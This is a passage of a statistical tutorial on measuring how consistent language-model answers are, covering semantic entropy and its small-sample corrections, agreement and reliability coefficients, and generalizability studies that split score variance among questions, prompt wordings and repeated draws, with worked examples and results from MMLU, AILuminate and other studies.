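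Dong and colleagues instead track which answers imply others. Their method passes the weight of a general answer to the more specific answers that imply it, computes the entropy over the most specific ones, and raises this uncertainty score if they contradict each other. Answers of "the 1920s" and "the early 20th century" then produce no uncertainty. The method raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers by up to 0.071 over semantic entropy. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, and guessing gives 0.5. The gain was negligible where one answer rarely implied another.

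The method can also exaggerate disagreement. Suppose that eight draws give "the 1920s", one gives 1926 and one gives 1929. The eight general answers count in full towards both years, so each year ends up with half the weight. The score is the same as if five draws had given 1926 and five had given 1929, even though all ten answers in the first case agree on the decade and only two name a year. Readers should check the answers before concluding that they are split between two dates.

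### Long answers

Two long answers rarely agree on everything. If two answers have a 95% chance of matching on each of ten claims, independently, they match on all ten only 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of a model's answers and the number of clusters they form when grouped by meaning. When every answer is in its own cluster, a score based on cluster sizes is at its extreme, so ten answers that differ in one detail get the same score as ten answers with nothing in common.

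Nguyen and colleagues drop the clusters and combine the similarities of all pairs of answers into one score. They measure similarity by shared word sequences, NLI verdicts or embeddings. This suits summaries and translations, where partial agreement is meaningful. It is riskier for facts, since a sentence that names G12C and one that names G12D would again count as nearly the same.

For factual checks it is usually better to split a long answer into claims. Farquhar and colleagues did this with 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people:

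1. A model breaks the biography into single factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes questions that the claim would answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times.
4. Software computes the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, and averages the result over that claim's questions.

Regenerating the text would not have worked, because one draw might describe the person's family and the next their career. Such differences would show uncertainty about what to mention, not about the facts. The second step needs checking by hand, since a question such as "Was she born in 1931?" reveals the claim it is meant to test.

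A collection of claims can be too large to compare every pair. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) uses embeddings to find each claim's nearest neighbours and tests entailment only between the claim and those neighbours. With 20 neighbours per claim and tests in both directions, 1,000 claims need 40,000 tests instead of about a million. A claim joins a cluster if it matches at least one member. This can link a chain of slightly different claims into one oversized cluster, so a later step breaks up the large ones.

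### Scoring one question

Suppose ten draws on the Sotorasib question give G12C six times, G12D three times and G12V once. The clusters have sizes 6, 3 and 1, and there are three common ways to score them.

The modal share is the size of the largest cluster divided by the number of draws, here 6/10 = 0.60.

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of draws whose answers match. Ten draws form 45 pairs. The six G12C answers form 15 matching pairs, the three G12D answers form 3, and the single G12V answer forms none. In total, 18 of the 45 pairs match, so pairwise agreement is 0.40.

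Semantic entropy measures how evenly the answers spread over the clusters. For each cluster, multiply its share by the natural logarithm of that share, then add the results and change the sign:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. With logarithms to base 2, the same answers score 1.30 bits, so it is important to state the unit. This discrete version needs only the answers. Another version weights each answer by the probability the model gave to its text. McCabe and colleagues found that the two versions were very close on average, so users lose little when a service hides the probabilities.

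The three scores respond differently to the same change in the answers:

| Cluster sizes in ten draws | Modal share | Pairwise agreement | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 6, 4 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.23 |
| Ten clusters of 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.30 |

The modal share is the easiest score to explain, and it fits the natural rule of using the most common answer if its share is high enough. But it ignores how the other answers divide. If a model names the same mutant in six of ten draws, it scores 0.60 whether the other four draws all name a second mutant or each name a different one. The modal share is also biased upward in small samples, and with a single draw it is always 1.

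Pairwise agreement estimates the chance that two people who ask the same question get the same answer. It is correct on average with two or more draws, so it is the best of the three for comparing questions with different numbers of draws. It also works without clusters, so it can be used when the matches are too inconsistent to form any, as with the dates.

Semantic entropy is the most sensitive to rare answers, so it helps to distinguish wavering from guessing. Most published work on detecting fabrications uses it, so results are easier to compare. However, its maximum rises with the number of draws, from 1.10 for three to 2.30 for ten. An entropy of 1.10 from three draws means that every answer was different, while the same value from ten draws could come from three answers that were about equally common.

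None of the scores is precise at ten draws. If a model gives the same answer in six of ten draws, a 95% confidence interval for that answer's long-run share runs from about 0.31 to 0.83.

### Why few draws make entropy too low

A small sample tends to miss rare meanings, which makes the estimated entropy too low. An answer with a 5% chance per draw has a 60% chance of never appearing in ten draws. The estimate can be too low even with only two possible answers. If a model answers G12C 70% of the time and G12D otherwise, the true entropy is 0.61 nats. Two draws match 58% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and differ 42% of the time, which gives 0.69. The average estimate is 0.29, less than half the true value.

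Ecologists face the same difficulty when a survey misses rare species, and McCabe and colleagues adapt one of their remedies, the Good-Turing estimate. Let k be the number of clusters seen, n the number of draws and f1 the number of clusters seen exactly once. The estimated number of meanings, including unseen ones, is

kn / (n − f1)

For the clusters of 6, 3 and 1, this is 3 × 10 / (10 − 1) = 3.3. One of the ten answers had a meaning that appeared only once, so the next answer has roughly a 10% chance of having a new meaning. The clusters seen so far then account for about 90% of the probability, and 3 / 0.9 = 3.3. This assumes that unseen meanings are about as common as those already seen. They are usually rarer, in which case there are more than 3.3 meanings in total.

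The formula has two limitations. If no cluster has just one member, it returns the number of clusters already seen. If every answer is different, as with the three birthdays in the opening example, it divides by zero. Those birthdays show only that three draws were too few to count the possible answers.

The statisticians Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen developed a correction for the entropy itself that starts from the same estimate. It first multiplies the shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 by 0.9, giving 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. It then divides each cluster's entropy term by the chance that ten draws would include a cluster of that size. That chance is nearly 1 for the largest cluster but only 0.61 for the smallest, so the smallest counts for much more than before. The total entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06 nats.

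McCabe and colleagues refine this by also using the entailment scores between answers to estimate the number of meanings. They tested five models of up to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions, treating the entropy from 100 draws as the true value. Their estimator had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. With ten draws from Llama-3.1-8B on a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error was 1.68 for the uncorrected entropy, 1.06 with the Chao-Shen correction and 0.80 with the new estimator. The new estimator can overestimate the entropy when a very rare answer appears early, as it did for three questions with one model.

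McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, take another route to the unseen probability. Their method looks for a self-consistent value, meaning an amount of unseen probability that ten draws would be expected to miss if that amount were correct. In simulations with ten draws from equally likely answers, the typical error depended heavily on how many answers were possible:

| Possible answers | Uncorrected | Chao-Shen | SENECA |
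|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 20 to 50 | 1.39 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The corrections matter most for questions with many possible guesses, such as a person's birthday. McCabe and Huang also point out that no estimator of entropy is unbiased in general, so a corrected figure may still be biased.

Better entropy estimates help only a little in finding wrong answers. In McCabe and Huang's tests on language models, five corrected estimators all beat the uncorrected entropy, but they were within 0.001 AUROC of one another. An estimate of the number of meanings did better than any of them. The small gain from correction makes sense because detection only requires ranking questions by how likely their answers are to be wrong, and a correction that raises nearly every score barely changes the ranking.

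The gain is larger with very few draws. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) starts from a prior belief about how many meanings a question is likely to have, learned from 200 other questions, and updates it with the answers and their probabilities. Over 12 combinations of model and question set, this raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.11 with two draws, but only by 0.003 to 0.03 with five. The method also tracks its own uncertainty, which gives a rule for when to stop drawing and lets it use more draws on harder questions. With that rule, it needed 59% as many draws as the original method for the same AUROC. In this form, the method needs the probability of each answer, which some hosted services don't provide.

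Uncorrected entropy is good enough to rank questions with ten draws each. A correction is worth making if the investigator reports the entropy value itself, compares questions with different numbers of draws, or can take only two or three draws per question.

### Scoring a set of questions

The simplest summary of stability over a set of questions is the average pairwise agreement. It can overstate a model's stability when there are few possible answers, because two runs that guess yes or no at random still match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement between two runs. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Suppose two runs each get half of the questions right, and their right-or-wrong scores match on 90% of the questions. Unrelated runs with this accuracy would match on 50%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

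Related coefficients cover other kinds of data. The first four rows follow a comparison by Stanford AIMS Lab:

| Coefficient | Number of runs | Kind of score | Copes with missing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 2 | Unordered labels | No |
| Weighted kappa | 2 | Ordered labels, such as grades | No |
| Fleiss's kappa | Any | Unordered labels | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any | Any, given a measure of distance | Yes |
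| Intraclass correlation | Any | Numbers | Depends on the method |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Observed disagreement is calculated by comparing answers to the same question across runs, and expected disagreement by comparing answers from the whole set regardless of question. Alpha is the most convenient choice for labels when there are more than two runs and an occasional answer is blank.

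The intraclass correlation is the reliability from classical test theory (variance between questions divided by total variance). It was 0.58 in the earlier example of four questions. For right-or-wrong scores, it is almost equal to kappa.

These coefficients were designed for raters who all use the same labels, but open questions don't share a set of labels. "G12C" is a possible answer to the Sotorasib question but not to a question about a birthday. Answers to different questions therefore almost never match, so the expected disagreement is close to 1 and alpha nearly equals the plain average of pairwise agreement. The correction for chance is useful only if the questions share a set of labels, such as yes and no or the letters A to D.

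Scoring answers as right or wrong gives them shared labels but discards the disagreements that matter most for detecting fabrication. If a model invents three different birthdays, all three score 0, so the model appears perfectly consistent on that question when the coefficient is based on correctness. Investigators need to use the clusters of matching answers to measure how stable the content is.

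It also matters whether a coefficient describes one answer or the total of many. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty recommend McDonald's omega, which treats repeated judgements like items on a questionnaire and estimates how much of the variance in their total comes from something they share. With 100 repetitions, omega can be high even if each judgement is unreliable. For example, if a single judgement has a reliability of 0.10 and the errors are independent, omega for the total of 100 is 0.92. The 0.10 is the relevant figure for someone who plans to ask the model for only one judgement.

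### How a reliability coefficient can mislead

Reliability falls to zero if a model does equally well on every question, as noted earlier, and it can be misleadingly low well before that point. Take two sets of questions scored right or wrong, both with an average error variance of 0.05:

| | Mixed set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 50% | About 94% |
| Variance between questions | 0.20 | 0.01 |
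| Error variance | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that two draws score differently | 10% | 10% |
| Reliability | 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80 | 0.01 / 0.06 = 0.17 |

A user would notice no difference in stability between the two sets, since the score changes between two draws 10% of the time in both. Reliability still falls from 0.80 to 0.17 because the easy questions differ so little in their scores. Kappa also falls, because two unrelated runs with 94% accuracy would match on 88% of the questions, so the observed agreement of 90% is barely better than chance.

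Both coefficients correctly measure how well one draw separates the questions the model handles well from those it handles badly. They are the wrong figures for deciding whether the model has become more stable, because adding hard questions could raise the reliability from 0.17 to 0.80 without any change in the model. For the same reason, comparing the reliabilities of two models is unsafe if the test is much easier for one of them.

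Reporting the error variance next to the coefficient solves this problem. Its square root, the standard error of measurement, is in the same units as the score and is 0.22 in both sets. For right-or-wrong scores, doubling the error variance gives the chance that two draws score differently, which most readers will find easier to interpret.

The error variance is also an average. A value of 0.05 over 100 questions could come from 100 questions that are each slightly unstable, or from 80 that never change and 20 on which the model is right half the time (20 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.05). Someone looking for fabrications would need to examine those 20, so researchers should publish the score for each question along with the summary.

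## Splitting the variation among questions, wordings and draws

Questions with identical stability scores can be unstable for different reasons. Suppose an investigator asks a model two questions, each in three wordings with ten draws per wording. Each question gets 18 "A" answers and 12 "B" answers, so the two have the same modal share, pairwise agreement and semantic entropy. But on question 1, the share of A is 0.9 under one wording, 0.8 under another and 0.1 under the third, while on question 2 it is 0.6 under all three. The answer to question 1 therefore depends mostly on the wording, whereas the answer to question 2 varies between draws to the same degree under every wording.

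A variance component is the part of the total variation that comes from one source, such as the wording. An investigator can use the components to decide what to collect more of. Extra draws under one wording would add little precision for question 1, and extra wordings have no special value for question 2.

### One question without an answer key

Each A counts as 1 and each B as 0, regardless of which is correct. The variance of the scores is p(1 − p), where p is the share of 1s, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both questions.

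By the law of total variance, this total equals the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within the groups. Here the groups are the wordings. For question 1:

- Between wordings: (0.3² + 0.2² + 0.5²) / 3 = 0.127
- Within wordings: (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 3 = 0.113

For question 2, all of the variance (0.24) is within wordings and none is between them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same law to whole benchmarks, grouping the draws by question.

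These figures describe only the 30 answers collected. An investigator usually wants to know about all acceptable wordings and unlimited draws, which requires two corrections. First, three wordings lie closer to their own average than to the average of all wordings, so the squared differences should be divided by two instead of three, giving 0.38 / 2 = 0.19. Dividing by nine instead of ten for the draws likewise raises 0.113 to 0.126. Second, shares based on ten draws differ a little by chance even when the wordings are equivalent, which adds about 0.126 / 10 = 0.013 to the variance between wordings. After subtracting this, the unbiased estimates for question 1 are 0.177 for wording and 0.126 for draws.

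The same steps for question 2 give 0.267 for draws and 0 − 0.267 / 10 = −0.027 for wording. A true variance can't be negative, but this estimate is below zero because the three wordings gave identical counts of A, and even equivalent wordings would usually differ slightly by chance, with perhaps seven, six and five answers of A. If wording has no effect, identical counts occur in only about 4% of experiments, but the estimate is negative well over half the time.

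Investigators conventionally report a negative variance estimate as zero. When they average estimates over many questions, they should keep the negative values until they have computed the average, because replacing each one with zero raises it.

Three wordings are also too few to estimate the size of the component precisely. A standard approximate 95% interval around the 0.177 runs from 0.04 to 7.5, although the variance of shares between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. The data therefore show that phrasing matters for question 1 but give little indication of how much.

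*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a smaller design that measures the two spreads separately. For each model and question, it takes the standard deviation over ten seeds with one prompt, then over 30 prompt variants at temperature zero. The second measure is weaker because each variant contributes only its most likely answer. If two wordings had A-shares of 0.55 and 0.45, one would give A and the other B, so a small difference in probability would look like a complete reversal. The paper's rule for refusals is worth copying. If fewer than two valid answers come back, it records the spread over seeds as undefined instead of zero.

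### From one question to many

A G-study is a study that estimates variance components. With many questions, each in the same set of wordings, the usual model is:

score = overall average + question + wording + question × wording + draw

Each term after the average has its own variance component. If the scores are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the terms mean the following:

- **Question:** how much easier or harder this question is than the average one.
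- **Wording:** how much this wording raises or lowers scores on all questions alike.
- **Question × wording:** how much this wording helps or hurts on this question in particular, beyond its general effect.
- **Draw:** how far this one answer departs from the long-run average for this question in this wording.

A small invented example shows the estimation. It takes the two questions above, counts A as correct, and adds two more. The entries are shares correct over ten draws:

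| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Question 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Question 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| Question 4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The classical method starts from mean squares. A mean square is a sum of squared differences divided by the number of differences that are free to vary. The four question averages differ from 0.55 by 0.05, 0.05, 0.35 and −0.45, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.33. Each average is taken over 30 answers, and three of the four differences are free to vary, so the mean square for questions is 30 × 0.33 / 3 = 3.30.

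That figure isn't yet the question component, because chance and the interaction also make the question averages differ. Theory gives the expected mixture in each mean square:

| Source | Mean square | Expected mixture | Component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 3.30 | draw + 10 × interaction + 30 × question | 0.097 | 34% |
| Wording | 1.30 | draw + 10 × interaction + 40 × wording | 0.023 | 8% |
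| Question × wording | 0.40 | draw + 10 × interaction | 0.026 | 9% |
| Draw | 0.137 | draw | 0.137 | 49% |

The investigator solves for the components from the bottom of the table up. The draw component is 0.137. The interaction component is (0.40 − 0.137) / 10 = 0.026, the wording component is (1.30 − 0.40) / 40 = 0.023, and the question component is (3.30 − 0.40) / 30 = 0.097. Stanford AIMS Lab calls this the method of moments and describes it as the easiest but crudest way to estimate components, since it uses only these simple summaries of the data.

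Most researchers now fit a mixed model instead, which estimates all the components together. In R, with the lme4 package, the formula is:

`score ~ (1|question) + (1|wording) + (1|question:wording)`

The draw component is the variance left over after these terms. The software estimates the components by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which searches for the values under which the observed data are most probable. REML can handle missing data, such as cells where the model refused to answer. It never returns a negative variance, but stops at zero and warns of a "singular fit". Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, notes that such zeros are routine when the true variance is small, and asks researchers to report them.

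The model above assumes that "wording 2" is the same for every question, such as a template that puts "Answer in one phrase" before each. Often an investigator rewrites each question separately. The second version of the Sotorasib question then has no connection with the second version of a question about a birthday, so there is no general effect of "wording 2" to estimate. In that case `(1|wording)` should come out of the formula, and the interaction term covers all variation between the versions of a question. In the example, that variation would be 0.049, the sum of the wording and interaction components.

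*Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how altered prompts affect benchmark scores, treats its alterations this way. Its main analysis has only two components, one for the question and one for the prompt, so the prompt component also includes run-to-run variation. The paper describes this component as an upper bound on the effect of the prompts alone.

### Why each cell needs several draws of its own

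A cell is one combination of question and wording. With one draw per cell, the investigator would see a single B for question 1 in wording 3 and couldn't tell whether that wording misleads the model or the draw was unlucky. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about models and questions, where a single trial can't separate a model's particular weakness on one question from a bad guess. In the worked example, an investigator with one draw per cell could estimate only the sum of the two components, 0.026 + 0.137 = 0.163. Two draws per cell are enough in principle to separate them, though more give a steadier estimate.

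Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons. They split the squared gap between the ratings and pupils' learning gains among models, prompts, rating tasks and transcripts. The largest share, 24%, was the four-way interaction merged with random noise, and so remained unexplained. The median estimate of the prompts' share was 2%, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 58%, which is a reason to use more than a few prompts.

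Draws belong inside their own cells. Draw 7 on one question has nothing in common with draw 7 on another, even if the investigator's spreadsheet puts both in a column called "run 7". The model above therefore has no term for the run number. Kishore treats model ratings of second-language learners' responses in the same way, with runs nested within each combination of response, prompt and model. (A date is different. If the seventh round of questions went out on a Tuesday for every question, a change in the service that day could affect them all, and the date becomes a facet.)

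Reusing a seed breaks this independence. If every question in round 7 runs with seed 7, the sampler receives the same random numbers each time. A number that tips the sampler towards the letter B at some step will do so in every question whose answer letter comes at that step. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested small models for such links by checking whether groups of questions tended to be right or wrong in the same rounds. It detected no link in twelve runs where each answer had its own seed, but found a clear one when all questions in a round shared a seed, and also when they shared the same solved examples in the prompt. The test would miss a link confined to a handful of questions. Giving every answer its own seed, and recording it, is an easy way to avoid links caused by shared seeds.

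### Turning answers into numbers

These calculations need numbers, but most answers are names, dates or options. When there is an answer key, the obvious choice is to score each answer as correct or incorrect, and the question component then reflects differences in difficulty. But this scoring treats all wrong answers as the same, as the invented birthdays showed. If one wording of the Sotorasib question always produces G12D and another always produces G12V, both are scored as incorrect, so the wording component is 0.

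Scoring each answer by whether it matches the most common one requires no answer key. The most common answer must be taken from all the draws on that question, across all wordings. If it is taken separately for each wording, the disagreement between wordings almost disappears from the scores. For question 1, the most common answers would be A, A and B, with shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the raw variance between wordings would fall from 0.127 to 0.002.

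Even when done properly, this coding ignores how the other answers divide, as the modal share does. The question component now reflects how dominant the top answer is, so a false answer that the model gives every time scores as high as a correct one. And if 16 answers are A and 14 are B, a few more draws could change which one serves as the reference.

Counting disagreements avoids these losses when estimating wording and draw effects on open questions. On question 1, two draws under the same wording disagree 25% of the time on average (9, 16 and 9 of the 45 pairs for the three wordings), and two draws under different wordings disagree 61% of the time. Half the difference, (0.607 − 0.252) / 2, is 0.177, the same wording component as before. Half of 0.252 is the draw component, 0.126. On question 2, draws disagree 53% of the time under the same wording and 48% under different wordings, which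 gives the same slightly negative estimate of the wording component as before.

This works for any number of semantic clusters and needs neither a key nor a reference answer. Averaging the two percentages over questions shows how often the answer changes when someone repeats the question and how often it changes when someone rephrases the question. The method gives no question component because answers to different questions share no labels.

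### Components in two benchmarks

Messing ran large G-studies on two public benchmarks. For MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, three older models answered 200 questions in five wordings, at three temperatures (0, 0.7 and 1), eight times each, for 72,000 calls. AILuminate is a safety benchmark in which models act as judges of other models' replies. Here the items were 141 replies from four models, and three judges graded each as safe or unsafe with the same numbers of wordings, temperatures and repeats. The April 2026 version of the paper gives these shares of the variance in a single score:

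| Component | MMLU | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 49.6% | 22.1% |
| Item × model (MMLU) or item × judge (AILuminate) | 20.6% | 44.2% |
| Residual, including draws | 19.8% | 28.5% |
| Item × wording | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| All others | 2.5% | 1.2% |

On MMLU, the general effect of wording accounted for only 0.5% of the variance, while the interaction between question and wording accounted for 7.6%. Rephrasing changed which questions the models got right but hardly changed how many. Someone who compared total accuracy across prompts would therefore conclude that wording barely matters, which may be good enough for a leaderboard but is misleading for checking individual answers. The interaction's variance of 0.011 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.10, so rephrasing a question typically moved the chance of a correct answer by around ten percentage points.

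The residual contains any interactions among three or more facets as well as draw-to-draw variation. It may still be too small, because a third of the calls used temperature zero and the paper lists a fixed seed of 42, both of which can hide variation between draws.

On AILuminate, the judges disagreed mainly about which replies were safe. Mixing strong and weak judges might have caused part of this, so Messing compared three panels on a set of 24 items. Better judges didn't agree more: the item × judge share of the variation was 24% for the original panel, 28% for three open-weight models and 61% for three leading closed models of early 2026. The original panel's share also differed between the two sets of items (44% and 24%), which is a good reason not to apply a percentage from one study to another.

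Another version of the paper reports shares of the variance in the benchmark's average score. For AILuminate, differences in the judges' general strictness account for the largest share, 43.8%. This is easy to confuse with the 44.2% above, but item × judge accounts for only 16.7% here. Noise between repeats accounts for less than 0.5%, because averaging over so many calls removes most of it. Percentages from different G-studies are directly comparable only if they are shares of the same variance.

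The measurement scale can change a share just as much. The figures in the table treat scores as 0s and 1s. Messing also fitted a model on the log-odds scale, where the score is the logarithm of the chance of "safe" divided by the chance of "unsafe". On that scale, the share for item × judge on AILuminate rose from 44% to 87%. The judges called 94% of replies safe, and the log-odds scale stretches differences near the ends. Going from 0.94 to 0.99 adds 1.84 to the log-odds, while going from 0.50 to 0.55 adds only 0.20. A judge who gives the same verdict on an item every time has infinite log-odds, which probably pushed the estimate up further. When judges compared pairs of replies for political leaning, with less lopsided verdicts, the same share barely changed between scales (37.8% and 37.5%).

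Both scales are valid, but the probability scale is easier to use for planning a study because its variance components combine directly into the error of an average score. A percentage of the variance is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which scale was used and the overall rate of positive scores.

### Error bars, budgets and pilot studies

Messing also tested whether ordinary error bars allow for this variation. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items, using one prompt, one model or judge, and one temperature. There were 45 such combinations for each task. For each one, Messing checked whether the 95% interval contained the average over the full design (on MMLU, the full average for that model). The corrected intervals add the estimated components for the other facets:

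| Task | Ordinary standard error too small by | Ordinary intervals that contain the average | Corrected intervals that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 57% | 93% | 93% |
| AILuminate safety | 43% | 80% | 93% |
| Political leaning, scored 1 to 5 | 41% | 49% | 93% |

The ordinary standard error was least accurate on MMLU, but its intervals still had adequate coverage because prompts had little effect on two of the three models. The test was also lenient because every combination used the same items as the average it was compared with, so an unrepresentative set of items couldn't cause a miss.

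Adding items narrows the ordinary interval but leaves it centred on the result of one particular prompt, judge and temperature. In Messing's simulation, the interval contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and only 5% of the time with 2,000. Messing enlarged some of the components to make the effect visible, so the direction of this result is more trustworthy than the numbers.

Researchers can then use the components to decide how to divide calls among questions, wordings and draws, through the calculations in the next section. On MMLU, Messing compared three ways to divide the same number of calls and measured the error against the answer key. Asking each question three times in one wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan based on the components. Using every call on a new question reduced the error until the pool of 200 ran out. The component-based plan moved on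 to new wordings at that point, and reached about half that error when the number of calls was larger. Its advantage over using only new questions therefore depends on running out of questions, which is common with a fixed benchmark but less so for someone who can write more.

For AILuminate, Messing projected that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full design of five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as one of each and reduce the standard error by only a further 5%. The best plan at the same cost as one of each would reduce the standard error by 9%.

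A small pilot can provide the components. Messing suggests these sizes:

| Purpose | Items | Wordings | Repeats | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest component | 30 | 2 | 3 | 180 calls, under $1 |
| Get usable estimates | 30 | 3 | 5 | 450 calls at one temperature with one judge; about $16 with three of each |

To test the larger pilot, Messing took a subset of that size from a full study of political leaning that used 54,000 calls per scoring method. The subset ranked the largest variance components correctly. Its projected variance for the full design was within 5.8% of the actual figure when judges compared pairs of replies, but 25.5% too low when they rated replies from 1 to 5, partly because some small components were estimated as zero. Since the pilot data were part of the full data, a new pilot would probably be somewhat less accurate.

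In Messing's simulations, the bias of the wording component was below 4% with three wordings. This bias is an average over a thousand simulated studies, and the estimate from any one study can still be far off, as the interval for question 1 showed. Intervals built from so few wordings contained the true value only 80% to 90% of the time, and Messing recommends widening them with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model and re-estimates the components each time. For a study of wording, it makes sense to use more than three wordings and fewer repeats of each.

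### Two measures of the same creative answers

Components also depend on what the investigator measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for things to do with a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and 100 draws for each combination. They scored every response for originality, on an automatic scale from 1 to 5, and for fluency, the number of ideas in it:

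| Source | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model × prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Draw | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Both columns are based on the same answers, yet the prompt's share of the variation is almost nine times as large for originality as for the number of ideas. This is partly by design, since several prompts asked for unusual ideas and none asked for more ideas. The scoring also contributes, because a response's originality is the average over all its ideas, nearly 50 in a typical response, and averaging removes much of the difference between draws, while counting ideas does not.

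The 36.4% reflects differences in strategy as well as wording, so it doesn't measure sensitivity to paraphrase. Five of the prompts used distinct strategies, such as telling the model that it was "the most creative person on the planet" or listing clichés to avoid. Four made only minor changes to the phrasing, format, order or spelling, and Haase and colleagues found that these gave about the same originality as the plain prompt. If all the prompts had been interchangeable wordings in the sense used here, their share of the variation would almost certainly have been much smaller.

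Their 95% interval for the prompt share, 35.8% to 37.1%, also overstates the precision of the estimate. They obtained it by resampling the draws within each combination of model and prompt, so it shows how much the share would change with new draws from the same models and prompts, but not with ten other prompts. The standard 95% interval for a variance estimated from ten prompts runs from about half the estimate to more than three times it. Generalizing to other prompts requires resampling or modeling the prompts as well.

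### When the scoring tool may be the source

A G-study splits the variation in scores, which depend on the scoring tool as well as the answers. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) revisits a study of how AI services describe 20 brands. The services gave 12,933 answers to 15 prompts in eight languages, and an automatic classifier scored each answer as negative, neutral or positive. Language accounted for 26.5% of the variance in scores and brand for 1.5%. On its face, this suggests that the language of a question affects the tone of the answer far more than the brand does.

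Most of the language component depended on English. Its share fell to 5.1% without the English answers, but stayed between 26.8% and 28.0% when any other language was left out. The classifier marked 36.5% of English answers as negative, against 0.7% in the other seven languages. Its developers had trained it to judge sentiment using tweets, and English was the only one of the eight languages in that data. The English answers may have been more critical, or the classifier may have missed criticism in the other languages. The stored scores can't distinguish between these explanations, and Żatuchin claims only that the result is highly sensitive to including English.

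The percentages alone would also have misled a reader about the brands, by suggesting that differences between them had become clearer. Without English, the brand share of the variance rose from 1.5% to 2.2%, but only because the total variance fell by 65% while the brand variance fell by 47%. A G-study should therefore report the variance components as well as the percentages. Nearly 92% of the scores were exactly zero, so a model designed for smoothly varying scores is also a rough approximation. The revised paper drops the earlier version's advice on how to divide a budget among repeats, prompts and languages.

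The same problem can affect a study of wordings. If one wording leads a model to answer in full sentences and another in single words, a judge that sorts answers by meaning may split the sentences into more clusters. The wording component would then reflect the judge's errors on long answers, even if the model gave the same fact every time. Żatuchin recommends having people label a sample of answers from every language and type of prompt, without seeing the automatic scores. For factual questions, reading a few dozen answers to each wording would usually reveal the problem.

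Another remedy is to make the tool a facet. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) measures models' preferences among outcomes with several instruments, or ways of eliciting a preference. It then compares how much models differ in their ordering of the outcomes with how much a model's ordering changes between instruments. If the second component makes up nearly all of their sum, the result describes the pairing of a model with an instrument and is little evidence about the model itself. For repeated answers, an investigator can have two different judges sort the same stored answers and add the judge as a facet in the statistical model. This requires no new draws, and a wording effect that appears under only one judge most likely comes from that judge.

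## Choosing how many wordings, draws and models to use

A decision study (D-study) uses the variance components from a G-study to predict how precise a different design would be, without new data. The rule Brennan gives is to divide each component by the number of conditions that the final score averages over.

Suppose an investigator wants to know how often a model answers A to one question, averaged over all acceptable wordings. With V wordings and R draws of each, the rule gives:

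error variance = wording component / V + draw component / (V × R)

Question 1 in the previous section had components of 0.177 for wording and 0.126 for draws. The standard error is the square root of the error variance. With thirty calls to spend, it depends heavily on how the investigator divides them:

| Design | Error from wording | Error from draws | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 30 draws | 0.177 | 0.004 | 0.43 |
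| 3 wordings, 10 draws each | 0.059 | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| 10 wordings, 3 draws each | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.15 |
| 30 wordings, 1 draw each | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.10 |

The error from draws is the same in every row because every design collects thirty answers. The first design uses only one wording, so even a thousand draws would leave a standard error of 0.42, which is large for a share between 0 and 1.

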